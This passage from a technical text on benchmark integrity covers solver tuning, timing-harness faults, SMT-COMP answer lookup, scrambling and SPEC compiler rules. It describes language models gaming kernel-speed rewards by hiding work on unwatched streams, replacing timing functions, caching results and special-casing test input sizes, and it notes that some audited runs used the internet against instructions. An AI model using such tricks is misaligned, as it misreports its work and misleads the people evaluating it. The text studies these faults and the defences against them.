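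The same approach gives a weaker assurance for the optimality gap. The delivery company could let the tuner choose any tolerance, as long as the resulting plans are within 2% of the known optimal costs on the training problems. The tuner might find that a tolerance of 10% is enough, because the solver often finds a good plan long before it can prove how good the plan is. On a new problem, the optimal cost would be unknown, and the solver would guarantee only that the plan is within 10% of it. The company would have evidence that its plans are usually within 2%, but no proof for any particular plan. This is a reasonable choice for daily delivery routes, but not if a contract requires proof that each plan is within 2%.

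Tuning can make plans more expensive even when the tolerance is fixed. With a 2% tolerance, the default configuration might typically return plans that cost 0.5% more than the best possible. A tuner that minimises only runtime could choose a configuration whose plans typically cost 1.9% more than the best possible, which is still within the tolerance. If the company spends about £100 million a year on deliveries, the difference is about £1.4 million a year. The company should therefore measure the cost of the plans as well as the runtime, and include both in the score if both matter.

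## Speedups that exist only on the clock

A checker can confirm that a solver's answer is right, but not that the harness measured the time correctly. If the timing is wrong, the tuner optimises the error along with the runtime, and the speedup disappears when someone times the solver another way.

### Accidents in the harness

The published comparison of GGA++ and SMAC, in which a typo turned correct answers into timeouts, had a second fault. In the SMAC runs, the wrapper, the part of the harness that starts and stops the solver, launched the solver through a shell, a program that runs other programs. At the cutoff the wrapper killed the shell, but the solver kept running, sometimes for days. When Eggensperger and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with the original wrapper, abandoned runs piled up until their 16-core machine slowed down and stopped responding.

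They then tested this fault on its own by tuning the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat with a working wrapper and a broken one, using 80 runs of SMAC for each. The two did equally well at first. But only one of the five machines with the broken wrapper finished within the planned two days. A day later, three of the others were still frozen and nobody could reach the fourth. Before a machine freezes, the growing load can also make a configuration look slow just because the tuner tried it late.

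Shared disks caused similar trouble. On one computing cluster, hundreds of tuning experiments writing to the same disk slowed some solver runs by a factor of 100. On another, the researchers had made their benchmark folder read-only to protect it, so Python could not save a compiled copy of the wrapper. It recompiled the wrapper for every run and sent the file system a slow request each time, which made runs that needed less than a second hang for minutes. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend keeping temporary files on a local disk and, for single-core solvers, measuring CPU time, which counts only the time the processor spends on the solver.

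Measuring CPU time does not remove every such error. During SMAC's early development, the team compared it with ParamILS on a solver from the UBCSAT collection. One tuner gave the solver the full path to each formula's file and the other gave a shorter relative path. This changed the measured runtime by up to 20%, although the number of search steps stayed the same. UBCSAT kept its command line in the same area of memory as its working data, so a longer path shifted the data and changed how often the processor had to fetch it from slower memory.

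The difference was reproducible, so averaging more runs would only have made the wrong figure look more certain. Using the same wrapper for everything being compared avoids the problem. Someone who claims a 10% speedup can also repeat the measurement with the files in a different folder.

### Programs that mislead the timer

Nobody was searching for the fault in these accidents, but a tuner that writes the code being timed can find such faults and keep any code that exploits them. This happens when language models write GPU kernels.

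Much of this work uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task provides a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the goal is to write faster code that computes the same thing. The speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the new code's running time.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning with this speedup as the reward. A GPU can run several queues of operations, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. The model learned to put work on other streams, so the timer stopped before the work was done. If a calculation takes 9 milliseconds and the timer records only 0.5, it reports an 18-fold speedup. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) used this loophole, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold although the computation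 itself was no faster.

Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this. They changed the harness to wait for every stream before stopping the clock. They also dealt with three other tricks:

- Some programs returned an unfinished result and did the calculation only when the checker looked at it, after the timing had ended.
- Some made the problem smaller, for example by reducing the number of inputs processed together.
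- Some stored a result and returned it again when a new input appeared at the same memory address. The stored answer was occasionally close enough to pass the check.

After these fixes, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median 1.42 on the A100, the chip used for training. The loophole had therefore hidden some real gains, though they were much smaller than the false ones.

Nvidia researchers met the same tricks when they built *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), by Lin, Modi and colleagues, a benchmark of 235 GPU tasks. They had AI agents optimise the reference programs, and their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Four kinds of fault account for 560 of them:

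| Fault | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Putting work on streams the timer did not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing a correct result and returning it during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |

The most common fault was using lower precision, which really does make a program faster, but by making the calculation easier, much as loosening a solver's tolerance does. In the other three kinds of fault, which accounted for 301 submissions, the reported time was wrong for the work the task required. That count is a minimum because it includes only what the checks caught.

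A timing fault can be accidental. In one submission, the program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later, but a mismatch between two software libraries left the calculation out of the recording. The first pass calculated the correct answer, but the timed replays did almost nothing. Lin and colleagues list this as a sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could cause the same fault by accident, and the submission deserves rejection either way.

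### Avoiding the task

A tuner is especially likely to take shortcuts when it rarely finds a genuine solution. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model that often failed to write a working kernel. Programs that just called the PyTorch reference were probably the only ones to earn a reward, so training reinforced them. A stronger starting model helped, but it sometimes rewrote only the operations that needed little compute and left the heavier ones to PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any program that used PyTorch's own operations.

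*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six shortcuts of this kind. Some programs called the existing operation directly, or called it and then ran a custom kernel that only copied the result. Others ran a kernel that added zero or multiplied by one, or ran a kernel and discarded its output. In the remaining two, the program contained a kernel but never ran it.

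Their reward shows why this pays. A wrong program earns 0, and a correct program with speedup s earns

1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)).

The speedup, s, is relative to TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler. A program that calls an existing operation and runs about as fast as TorchInductor's version has s = 1 and earns 0.55, even though it contains no useful kernel. The timing is accurate, but whether the program is acceptable depends on the task. It may satisfy a user who only wants a fast program, but it doesn't give a user the new kernel they asked for.

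Tehrani and colleagues rejected such programs using an automatic code check and then a review by GPT-5. With one attempt per problem, the trained model wrote correct kernels for 77.0% of problems, up from 43.7% before training. Its average speedup rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, so its correct kernels were still slower on average than the compiler's. A larger agent system that used the trained model and searched through many candidates reached 2.12 and beat the compiler on 72.9% of problems.

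### Speedups from a slow baseline

A slow reference program inflates every speedup, even if the tuner uses no tricks:

speedup over the slow baseline = speedup over the fast baseline × (slow baseline's time / fast baseline's time).

Suppose the reference takes 120 milliseconds as supplied and 60 with a common setting turned on. A new kernel that takes 75 milliseconds is 1.6 times as fast as the reference as supplied, but 0.8 times as fast as the reference with the setting on.

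*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in KernelBench, whose reference programs multiplied matrices in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia chips since the A100 can do this much faster in a slightly less precise format called TF32, which PyTorch users can turn on with one line of code. Turning on TF32 made the reference programs more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

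They tested seven language models in May 2026 on an H200 chip, giving each model five attempts per problem and counting its fastest correct kernel. They also added hidden correctness tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the original rules and 0.88 under the new ones. These are geometric means, so doubling the speed on one problem and halving it on another cancel out. Under the new rules, no model averaged more than 1 at any of the three difficulty levels.

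The faster baseline mattered most for problems that chain several operations together. For GPT-5.5, it alone cut the average speedup on these problems from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests cut it to 0.85. For single operations, the hidden tests cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and adding the faster baseline cut it to 0.90.

TF32 reduces precision, which Lin and colleagues count as a fault when a submission goes too far. But the original comparison allowed new kernels to use TF32 while the reference did not use it. The same rule should apply to both, as with a solver's tolerance.

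Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the faster baseline penalises models for sensibly leaving matrix multiplication to Nvidia's own library. That choice may be good engineering, but the user would get almost all the same benefit from the one-line setting.

The figure of 0.88 also does not show that language models cannot write fast kernels. In a 16-bit format where the reference uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on chains of operations. The models had no compiler or timer feedback, which agent systems use to improve their code.

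Even the new baseline runs PyTorch without its compiler, so it is not always the fastest available. Li and colleagues' average speedups also depend on the baseline. On complete neural networks, the average was 2.96 over ordinary PyTorch but 1.98 over the compiled version. On single operations, it was 2.78 over ordinary PyTorch and 3.04 over the compiled version. A fair baseline is therefore the fastest version a user could easily get for each task.

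Lin and colleagues also compare kernels with a limit set by the hardware. They estimate the shortest possible time, T_min, from the amount of arithmetic and data movement and the chip's maximum speed at each. If the baseline takes T_b and the new kernel takes T, the score is

(T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

If the minimum time is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel scores 0.5 at 100 microseconds, 0.67 at 75 and 1 at 50. Speedup alone is a poor measure of how much faster a kernel could get. In their data, a kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times the minimum.

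Three KernelBench tasks were flawed in another way, because the correct answer was zero for every input. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw and returned zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235. These programs would pass any hidden test because they were always correct. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks because the speedups did not measure how well the model writes kernels.

The average also depends on which kernels count as correct. When Zhang and colleagues made the numerical tolerance ten times as strict, GPT-5.5's average on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although no kernel had become faster. The stricter tolerance cut the share of problems solved from 99% to 83%, and the kernels it excluded were mostly slow.

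### Hidden tests and six suspicious kernels

KernelBench's largest speedup, 374x, came from a task called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test, and ran a proper kernel for any other size.

Testing it on other sizes would therefore have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes the same and multiplied the values by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the ReLU shortcut and caught the most faults overall. The other changes also exposed honest mistakes, such as a formula that lost accuracy when its inputs were very large or very small.

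After both corrections, 453 kernels still appeared to beat the reference. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately review each kernel's code. Both models flagged the same six, which the researchers then examined themselves.

| Task | Written by | Speedup | Shortcut | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Matches labels to rows instead of columns | hack |
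| Running product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops when the product reaches zero | hack |
| Chain of six operations | GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | Assumes 64 channels | legitimate |
| Image-recognition network | GPT-5.5 | 1.7 | Assumes vectors of length 128 | legitimate |
| Combining image features | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Uses a constant instead of calculating a length | hack |
| Recurrent network | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers | hack |

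The two legitimate kernels rely on sizes stated in the task, and a fixed size lets the compiler produce faster code. They would be dangerous in a general library because they silently ignore data beyond 64 channels or 128 entries.

The first kernel in the table is plainly wrong. It passed because the task averages about a billion random values, so pairing labels with the wrong values barely changes the result. The fifth is correct unless a group of features is empty, which never happened with the test data. For the last kernel, the reference itself starts from random numbers, whose effect has almost vanished by the end of the calculation.

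The running product is harder to call a hack. Once a product is zero, multiplying it by any ordinary number leaves it at zero, so stopping early gives the right answer unless an infinite or invalid value comes later. But the speedup depends on the test data, because multiplying thousands of numbers between 0 and 1 soon gives a result so small that the computer rounds it to zero. With numbers between 0 and 3, the logarithm of each factor averages ln 3 − 1, or about 0.1, so the product tends to grow and the kernel can't stop early. Zhang and colleagues had to drop that test for this task because the reference returned infinite or invalid values. They also measured speed only on the original inputs, so the hidden tests could not show whether a speedup depended on the data.

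The count of four hacks is probably also too low because Claude flagged eight more kernels that GPT-5.5 accepted, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Including them would raise the number of faulty kernels from 4 to 12, or 2.6% of the 453. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly for how they handled invalid numbers and other rare cases.

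For the four tasks with hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompt and generated new kernels. None of the new kernels had the old fault. This suggests that hiding the test data helps, but a fresh attempt might have avoided an ordinary mistake, such as the mismatched labels, even with that data in the prompt.

### What each defence misses

Careful timing removes noise. Li and colleagues gave each candidate its own GPU, ran it and the reference in random order for 30 minutes, and remeasured any speedup above 3 on a second GPU. But a program that hides work from the timer does so on every GPU, so repetition alone would not have exposed the stream loophole. The harness also has to wait for all the work to finish and prevent submissions from tampering with its clock. Lin and colleagues run each submission in a separate process, forbid extra streams and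 check that the timing functions have not changed. None of these measures would catch the ReLU shortcut, because its measured time was correct.

The hardware limit provides another check on measured times. Lin and colleagues inspect any kernel that appears to run faster than the limit, but a false speedup can easily stay within it if the legitimate kernel is slow. A legitimate program can also run faster than the estimated limit, because the estimate doesn't account for the values in the data, such as when a task's answer is always zero.

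Random inputs make stored answers useless, provided the harness also changes where the inputs sit in memory. Lin and colleagues shift them by 256 bytes before each timed run. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) also describes how a program can request memory, receive the space that still holds the reference's output, and pass the check without calculating anything. Its harness prevents this by keeping that space occupied until the check is over. Tests with random inputs still miss errors that average out, as in the task with mismatched labels, and rare cases that the random generator never produces.

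Automatic inspection of the code works well for simple rules. Tehrani and colleagues' check follows every reference from the program's starting point and rejects the program if none leads to a custom kernel. However, a program passes even if its custom kernel only adds zero. Lin and colleagues also found submissions that hid ready-made machine code from inspection by disguising it as text.

A language model can recognise a pointless kernel that such rules miss, but its judgement is less reliable. For the running product, Claude wrongly said the kernel would fail on numbers of 1 or more, when it stops only at exactly zero. GPT-5.5 correctly said it would fail on infinite and invalid values. Accepting a flag only when both models agree avoids many false alarms, but it also let through the eight kernels that only Claude had flagged.

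Training can also make a false speedup less rewarding. Li and colleagues limited how far any reward could rise above the average, and had a second model examine sudden jumps. Tehrani and colleagues' formula gives a false 18-fold speedup a reward of almost 1, less than twice the 0.55 it gives for matching the compiler. These limits also reduce the reward for a real breakthrough, and they do not correct wrong measurements.

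The defences work best if the tuner cannot learn to avoid them. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes its rules against gaming in its specification but keeps the exact triggers private. Tehrani and colleagues' evaluation tool, by contrast, can give the model the reason a program was rejected and advice on avoiding the problem. This feedback helps the model correct an honest mistake, but it also shows a model that is gaming the evaluation what to change. Zhang and colleagues warn that feedback from hidden tests could have the same effect. The final evaluation therefore needs a held-out procedure here too. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further by timing kernels inside a complete serving system.

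Strict defences can also exclude good programs. Lin and colleagues ban extra streams, which rules out some legitimate ways of running work in parallel, though they expect the loss to be small for large calculations. Because new tricks keep appearing, a person also reviews every kernel the team considers as a new baseline.

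## Recognising the benchmark instead of solving it

GPT-5.5's shortcut for the ReLU task recognised the size of the test input. A solver can go further by recognising each individual test problem and returning an answer that someone stored in advance, without solving anything. The answer is correct and the measured time is accurate, so checking both may not reveal the trick.

### A solver that looks up the answers

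SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, takes its problems from a public library called SMT-LIB. In the main track, a solver only had to report whether a problem was satisfiable or unsatisfiable. In 2015 that track used 154,238 problems, and the library already listed the correct answer to every one.

*Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* (Tjark Weber, 2016) showed how easily a solver could exploit this. The organisers publish the problems on purpose, because anyone may add to the library, and solver developers who did so would otherwise have an advantage on their own problems. Weber reports that the organisers even encourage developers to study the problems and tune their solvers on them. But solvers must not recognise benchmarks by relying on "previously determined identifying syntactic characteristics", and doing so "is considered cheating".

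The organisers scrambled each problem before giving it to the solvers, to make it harder to recognise. Suppose a problem declares p and q and requires p < q and q < 5. The scrambler would rename p to x1 and q to x2, in order of appearance. It would then shuffle the conditions and reverse some comparisons at random, producing, for example, 5 > x2 and x1 < x2. But the new names still showed the original order, so anyone could undo the shuffling by sorting.

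Weber's solver worked as follows:

1. Before the competition run, Weber put all 154,238 public problems into a standard form. His program renamed the variables by order of appearance, wrote every comparison in one direction and sorted everything that the scrambler would shuffle.
2. He computed a short fingerprint of each standard form and stored it with the known answer. No two different forms had the same fingerprint.
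3. When the solver received a scrambled problem, it kept the names x1, x2 and so on, and put the rest into standard form in the same way.
4. It computed the fingerprint, looked it up and printed the stored answer.

In the example, both the original and the scrambled problem become x1 < x2 and x2 < 5.

The solver answered every problem correctly in a total of 7,729 seconds, on the same kind of machine and with the same limits as the competition. Weber compared this with the best 2015 result on each problem, which added up to 1,721,874 seconds, about 223 times as long, and included 482 timeouts. The lookup solver took at most 37 seconds per problem. Most of its work was reading and sorting files, and it could not have solved any new problem.

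Weber had no reason to think that anyone had cheated like this. Winners gain little except the respect of other researchers, and most entrants publish their source code, where a table of stored answers would be hard to hide.

### Why better scrambling only goes so far

Weber's improved scrambler adds a step that shuffles the names. The example might now become 5 > x1 and x2 < x1. Sorting gives x1 < 5 and x2 < x1, which no longer matches the stored form. To find the match, the lookup solver has to work out that x1 used to be q.

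Weber proved that recognising a scrambled problem is then as hard as graph isomorphism, which means deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. Any network can be written as a problem with one true-or-false variable for each point and, for each line, a condition that the variables at its two ends are equal. Two networks are the same apart from labels exactly when one of the resulting problems is a scrambled version of the other. A fast method for recognising scrambled problems would therefore solve graph isomorphism quickly too, and nobody knows a method for graph isomorphism that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

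The guarantee applies to the hardest cases, and most real problems are much easier. In the example, only one variable is compared with 5, so it can be identified. Weber suspected that many or all of the problems in the library might be easy to recognise even after the improved scrambling.

Later work supports Weber, although its purpose was to make solvers more consistent. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a program that puts problems into a standard form even when someone has shuffled both the conditions and the names. They made ten scrambled versions of each of 4,461 sampled problems. Their program turned all ten versions into the same text for 87% of the problems, compared with 12% for Weber's original program. It doesn't fully defeat Weber's improved scrambler, which also swaps the two sides of operations such as addition. The researchers expect those swaps to be harder to undo.

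A cheating solver may not need to undo the scrambling. Shuffling doesn't change how many conditions a problem has or how many additions it contains, so these counts could serve as a rough fingerprint. In *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*, Schurr, Bobot and colleagues describe a public database of the library's symbol counts, known answers and past competition results. The library's 2025 release has 450,472 problems with a single question each. They built the database for research, but it contains most of what a lookup table would need. Some different problems will have the same counts, but the solver could decline to answer when the matching problems have different known answers.

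SAT formulas already have a public fingerprint of this kind. The *Global Benchmark Database* (2024) offers "isohash" for finding and removing duplicates. It gives the same value to any two formulas that differ only in variable names and order, and occasionally to formulas that differ in other ways.

Duplicates matter for honest tuning too. Weber's program showed that about 22% of the 196,375 single-question problems then in the library had at least one scrambled twin, and one problem appeared in 1,499 versions. If a random 80% of the library goes into the training set, a held-out problem's only twin will be in that set about 80% of the time. A tuned solver can then benefit from memory even on held-out problems. *Collaborative Management of Benchmark Instances and their Attributes* (2020) reports duplicates under different file names even within single SAT Competitions. The fingerprint it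 proposes ignores comments but not the order of clauses, because reordering them changes how long a solver takes. This fingerprint suits a database of runtimes, but removing twins before a split requires something like isohash.

### The 2026 safeguards

The 2026 rules keep the ban on recognition in almost the same words (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). SMT-COMP runs its official scrambler on the problems in every track. The scrambler also deletes each file's information fields, one of which can contain the answer.

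Solvers may not read back files from earlier runs or communicate over a network. The harness enforces the first rule by giving each run a temporary disk in memory and deleting it afterwards. Without this, a solver could recognise a problem it had already been given during the competition. The rule doesn't affect a table that the developers included in the solver before submitting it.

The scrambler is public and takes a random seed. An entrant who knew the seed in advance could scramble the whole library and store a fingerprint of each exact result, however good the scrambler was. Winterer and colleagues therefore fix the seed only after the final deadline. It is the sum of numbers supplied by all the entrants and a figure based on the New York Stock Exchange's opening index on a later day, so the organisers can't choose it either. Fixing the seed late would not have stopped Weber, whose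 solver never received the seed.

A stronger safeguard is to require evidence for each answer. SMT-COMP's Single Query Track still accepts a bare "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", but the SAT Competition's main track requires a certificate, so a lookup solver would have to store an assignment or a proof for each formula, and proofs can be enormous. If the organisers had also shuffled the names, a solver that recognised the formula would still have to find the exact renaming to translate its stored certificate.

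### Storing luck without meaning to

Biere and Heule (2019) write in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* that they know of no attempt to cheat in the SAT Competition by looking up answers, but that something similar can happen by accident. Developers adjust a solver's parameters until it solves as many known formulas as possible, and the resulting values may store good decisions for those formulas. The solver then benefits from having been tuned on them, even though nobody wrote a lookup table.

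Scrambling can help detect this, because a decision that happens to suit one ordering of a formula is unlikely to suit another. But it also removes information that a solver may fairly use. Many solvers make their first guesses in the order the variables are numbered, and people who encode a problem often number the variables in a meaningful way. The 2003 SAT Competition shuffled its formulas completely. Experiments the next year found that solvers did worse on shuffled formulas, and the organisers later stopped shuffling them.

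Biere and Heule wrote a scrambler with adjustable strength. It can move variables and clauses a short distance or anywhere in the formula, and can swap true and false for some variables. They ran seven leading solvers from 2017 on 849 formulas, each in its original form and in 19 scrambled versions. The runs took more than 12 years of processor time. The table shows how many of the 350 formulas from the 2017 competition each solver solved.

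| Solver | Original formulas | Average over the 20 versions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple LCM | 208 | 203.9 | 4.0 |
| MapleCOMSPS | 184 | 183.0 | 3.0 |
| COMiniSatPS Pulsar | 181 | 180.9 | 2.6 |
| CaDiCaL | 180 | 175.2 | 5.4 |
| tch_glucose | 172 | 172.0 | 4.1 |
| Glucose 4.1 | 171 | 172.1 | 4.4 |
| glu_vc | 165 | 160.0 | 3.2 |

Individual solvers solved several more or fewer formulas, but the rankings hardly changed. Maple LCM came first and glu_vc last in all 20 versions. The ranking was less stable on the 2016 application formulas. CaDiCaL usually won there, but a mild reordering of the clauses would have given Maple LCM the better PAR-2 score.

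The same mild reordering, which moves each clause within a window of 10% of the formula, let Glucose 4.1 solve ten more of the 2017 formulas. None of the other solvers did worse with it. Papers often present a gain of ten solved formulas as evidence that a new technique works, but this gain came only from reordering clauses.

Selection alone would produce a gain of about this size. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. For Glucose 4.1, that is 172.1 + 1.87 × 4.4, or about 180, and the actual result was 181. A researcher who tries 20 small changes to a solver and reports the best can expect a similar gain even if none of the changes helps.

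A single comparison planned in advance is stronger evidence, but still not conclusive. If each of two runs varies with a standard deviation of 4.4, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2. A useless technique would gain ten or more formulas about one time in twenty. Biere and Heule suggest running the old solver on several mildly scrambled versions of the formulas and showing that the new solver beats all of those runs. Running both solvers on the same scrambled versions and comparing their averages would be fairer still, because the new technique couldn't win through a lucky ordering of its own.

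Biere and Heule also looked for signs that developers had fitted their solvers to known formulas. Most of the seven teams had probably used the 2016 formulas for tuning, but the 2017 formulas were new to them. On the 2016 application formulas, every solver solved more of the originals than it did on average across all versions, and the mean difference was four formulas. On the 2017 formulas, the mean difference was two. They say this could be overfitting or coincidence.

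The evidence looks weaker once the 2016 crafted formulas, which people designed as tests, are included, because on those the solvers did slightly worse on the originals than on average. Across all the 2016 formulas, the originals' advantage was about 2.0% of the formulas solved. In 2017, when the competition did not separate crafted formulas from the rest, it was 1.1%. Some memorisation is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

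### How much a configuration can remember

One way to separate memory from learning is to calculate how much information about particular problems a configuration could hold. A choice among k configurations can store at most log₂ k bits. Storing just the sat-or-unsat answers to Weber's 154,238 problems could take up to one bit per problem.

| What the tuner chooses | Number of choices | Most it can store |
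|---|---|---|
| Spear's 26 parameters | 8.34 × 10^17 | 60 bits |
| 63 CPLEX parameters | 10^37 | 123 bits |
| Riss's 214 parameters | 10^86 | 286 bits |
| A program of 1,000 bytes | 2^8,000 | 8,000 bits |

Ordinary parameters therefore can't hold a large answer table. The search stores even less than the table suggests, because a tuner that tries only 1,000 configurations can store only about 10 bits by choosing one of them.

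But 10 bits can be enough to produce a publishable result. Suppose 30 formulas are close to the time limit, and each configuration has an independent 50% chance of solving each one. A typical configuration solves 15 of them, and the best of 1,000 solves about 24. On 30 new borderline formulas, that configuration will again solve about 15. This is ordinary overtuning, and the parameter values would not look suspicious.

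Generated code has plenty of room for a table of benchmark answers. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write new SAT solvers for each of 189 families of formulas in the Global Benchmark Database. The solvers they selected have close to 900 lines of code each, and the average family has 168 formulas. A table with an 8-byte fingerprint and a 1-byte answer for each formula in an average family would take about 1.5 kilobytes.

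Such a table would have been useless, because a solver got credit only if a checker confirmed its certificate. Green and colleagues also instructed the model in the prompt to learn "reusable family structure, not instance identities" and not to store file names, fingerprints or individual formulas. The model worked with 80% of each family and never received results for the other 20%. They disabled web search because the database is public and the model could have found the held-out formulas online. They later audited all 567 runs, found seven that had used the internet or included someone else's solver, and reran those seven.

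On the held-out formulas, the new solvers' PAR-2 scores, including the time to check certificates, were on average about five times as good as those of the best of four competition winners for each family. Their held-out scores were typically only 1% worse than their training scores. A lookup table would have failed on every formula that was not a copy of a training formula. The database contains shuffled versions of some formulas, so a random split may put some copies of training formulas in the held-out set, but these are unlikely to explain gains across so many families.

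One of these solvers recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, since there are more rooks than rows. This uses knowledge about a kind of problem, so the same code works for a board of any size, whereas a lookup table needs a new entry for every formula.

Even so, 97% of the selected solvers check whether a formula has the expected structure, and most refuse anything else. Under a literal reading of the SMT-COMP rule, encoding features that a developer identified in advance might count as "identifying syntactic characteristics". Under a more sensible reading, the rule would ban the use of features that pick out one stored problem but allow the use of those that any future problem of the same kind would share. The distinction is less clear when there are very few problems of that kind, as when a compiler optimisation fits only one benchmark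 program.

A solver can also learn how a family of formulas is written instead of the underlying problem. In a family called coloring-clique, the only formula with shuffled variables and clauses happened to be in the held-out set. The new solver could not handle it, and its score for the family was about 10,000 times worse than the baseline's. Without that formula, its score was 14 times better than the baseline's, before counting checking time. A user whose formulas always come from the same program would never notice the weakness, but any claim for this solver has to exclude shuffled formulas.

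Held-out formulas can't always show where a solver's knowledge came from. One algebra family has only eight formulas, two of them held out. The best baseline solver solved neither, but one new solver solved one of them by testing a single fixed construction with 21 elements. The model may have worked out this construction from the six training formulas or recalled it from published mathematics. Which one happened doesn't matter to a user with similar problems, but it does to anyone who wants to know whether the model can find such constructions itself.

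Problems from a new source give a better test than another random sample of a public collection. Green and colleagues built one solver from comparisons of nine encryption, image and network circuits, then ran it on 32 comparisons of circuits from four other designs. It was 2.8 times as fast as the tool engineers normally use, or 1.2 times if it also had to check its certificates. A second solver was faster on eight of 16 new circuit comparisons but rejected the other eight without solving them, while the usual tool solved all 16. The new solvers for two program verifiers were faster than the usual ones on held-out formulas from the original programs, but slower on new programs.

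## Compilers tuned to a benchmark program

A compiler optimisation can fit one benchmark program so closely that it speeds up almost nothing else. The compiled program still gives correct answers, and it really does run faster, so checking its output and timing it accurately will not detect this. Compiler makers have good commercial reasons to write such optimisations, and the organisation behind the best-known processor benchmark has rules against them.

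### What a compiler autotuner searches

An autotuner searches a compiler's settings. The simplest settings are flags, which turn an optimisation on or off or set its strength. Intel lists eight flags for one of its benchmark results, including `-flto`, which optimises across source files, and `-funroll-loops`, which repeats the body of a loop so that the processor spends less time counting and jumping.

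An autotuner may also choose the order of the compiler's passes, because one pass can expose code that another can improve. Suppose a function prints extra messages when its `debug` argument is true, and a program always calls it with false. The pass that deletes unused code can remove the code for these messages only after another pass has copied the function into the place that calls it, where `debug` is always false.

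Tile size sets how much of a large array a program works on at a time. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the obvious way means reading about 2n³ numbers, counting repeats, and the processor may have to fetch most of them from slow memory. If the compiler splits the work into b × b tiles that fit in the processor's small, fast cache, the processor can use each number b times per fetch, which cuts the total to about 2n³/b fetches. With n = 300 and b = 30, that is 1.8 million fetches instead of up to 54 million. Larger tiles save more until they no longer fit in the cache, so the best size depends on the machine.

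People who search these settings treat the compiler as fixed. The compiler's developers can also change the transformations it applies, so for them the fixed procedure is the processor together with the benchmark's programs and timing code.

### Why compiler makers care about SPEC

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit founded in 1988 whose members include hardware and software companies, universities and researchers. Its SPEC CPU benchmarks are mostly real applications, such as a Python interpreter and a chess program. SPEC supplies the source code and the tester supplies the compiler and the machine, so the score depends on both. According to ServeTheHome, a server review site, SPEC CPU has become one of the main ways to compare processor designs.

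For each program, SPEC's tools divide the time on a reference machine by the time on the tested machine. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. If one program out of n becomes f times as fast, the overall score rises by a factor of

f^(1/n).

The integer suites in CPU 2017, the version in use until this year, have ten programs each. Doubling the speed of one program therefore raises the score by 7.2%, as much as making all ten 7.2% faster. Doubling one program's speed may be much easier for a compiler team than speeding up all ten.

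### What the rules permit

The SPEC rules for CPU 2017 require an optimisation to generate correct code for a class of programs larger than the benchmark suites. It must also improve performance for a class larger than the suites, and the vendor must specify a class of programs for which it recommends the optimisation. The rules therefore exclude transformations that would break other programs, as well as those that are harmless to other programs but don't speed them up.

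Testers can publish two kinds of score. For a "base" score, they must use the same compiler and flags, in the same order, for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. The base score represents what a user would get if they wanted speed but wouldn't tune each program separately. For a "peak" score, testers may choose different flags for each program.

| Practice | Base | Peak |
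|---|---|---|
| Different optimisation flags for each program | no | yes |
| Feedback from a run on the training input | no | yes |
| Feedback from the scored input before compiling | no | no |
| Promises about the program that the compiler has not verified | no | yes |
| Regrouping floating-point sums | yes | yes |
| Replacing standard matrix routines with a vendor's library | no | yes |
| Benchmark file, variable or subroutine names in a flag | no | no |

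The promises in the table are flags that tell the compiler, for example, that two pointers never refer to the same memory. A wrong promise can make a program crash or give wrong results, so SPEC bans these flags from base. Testers may still use a flag that promises the code follows the language standard, but they must then apply it to every program in that language. SPEC is more lenient about regrouping sums, even though this can change the results. It relies on comparing each program's output with the expected output, usually within a tolerance.

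SPEC applies the base rule strictly. With version 15 or later of the GNU compiler, the benchmark xalancbmk compiles only with an extra flag that turns an error back into a warning. The flag has nothing to do with speed, but SPEC still tells testers to apply it to all of base, not just to xalancbmk.

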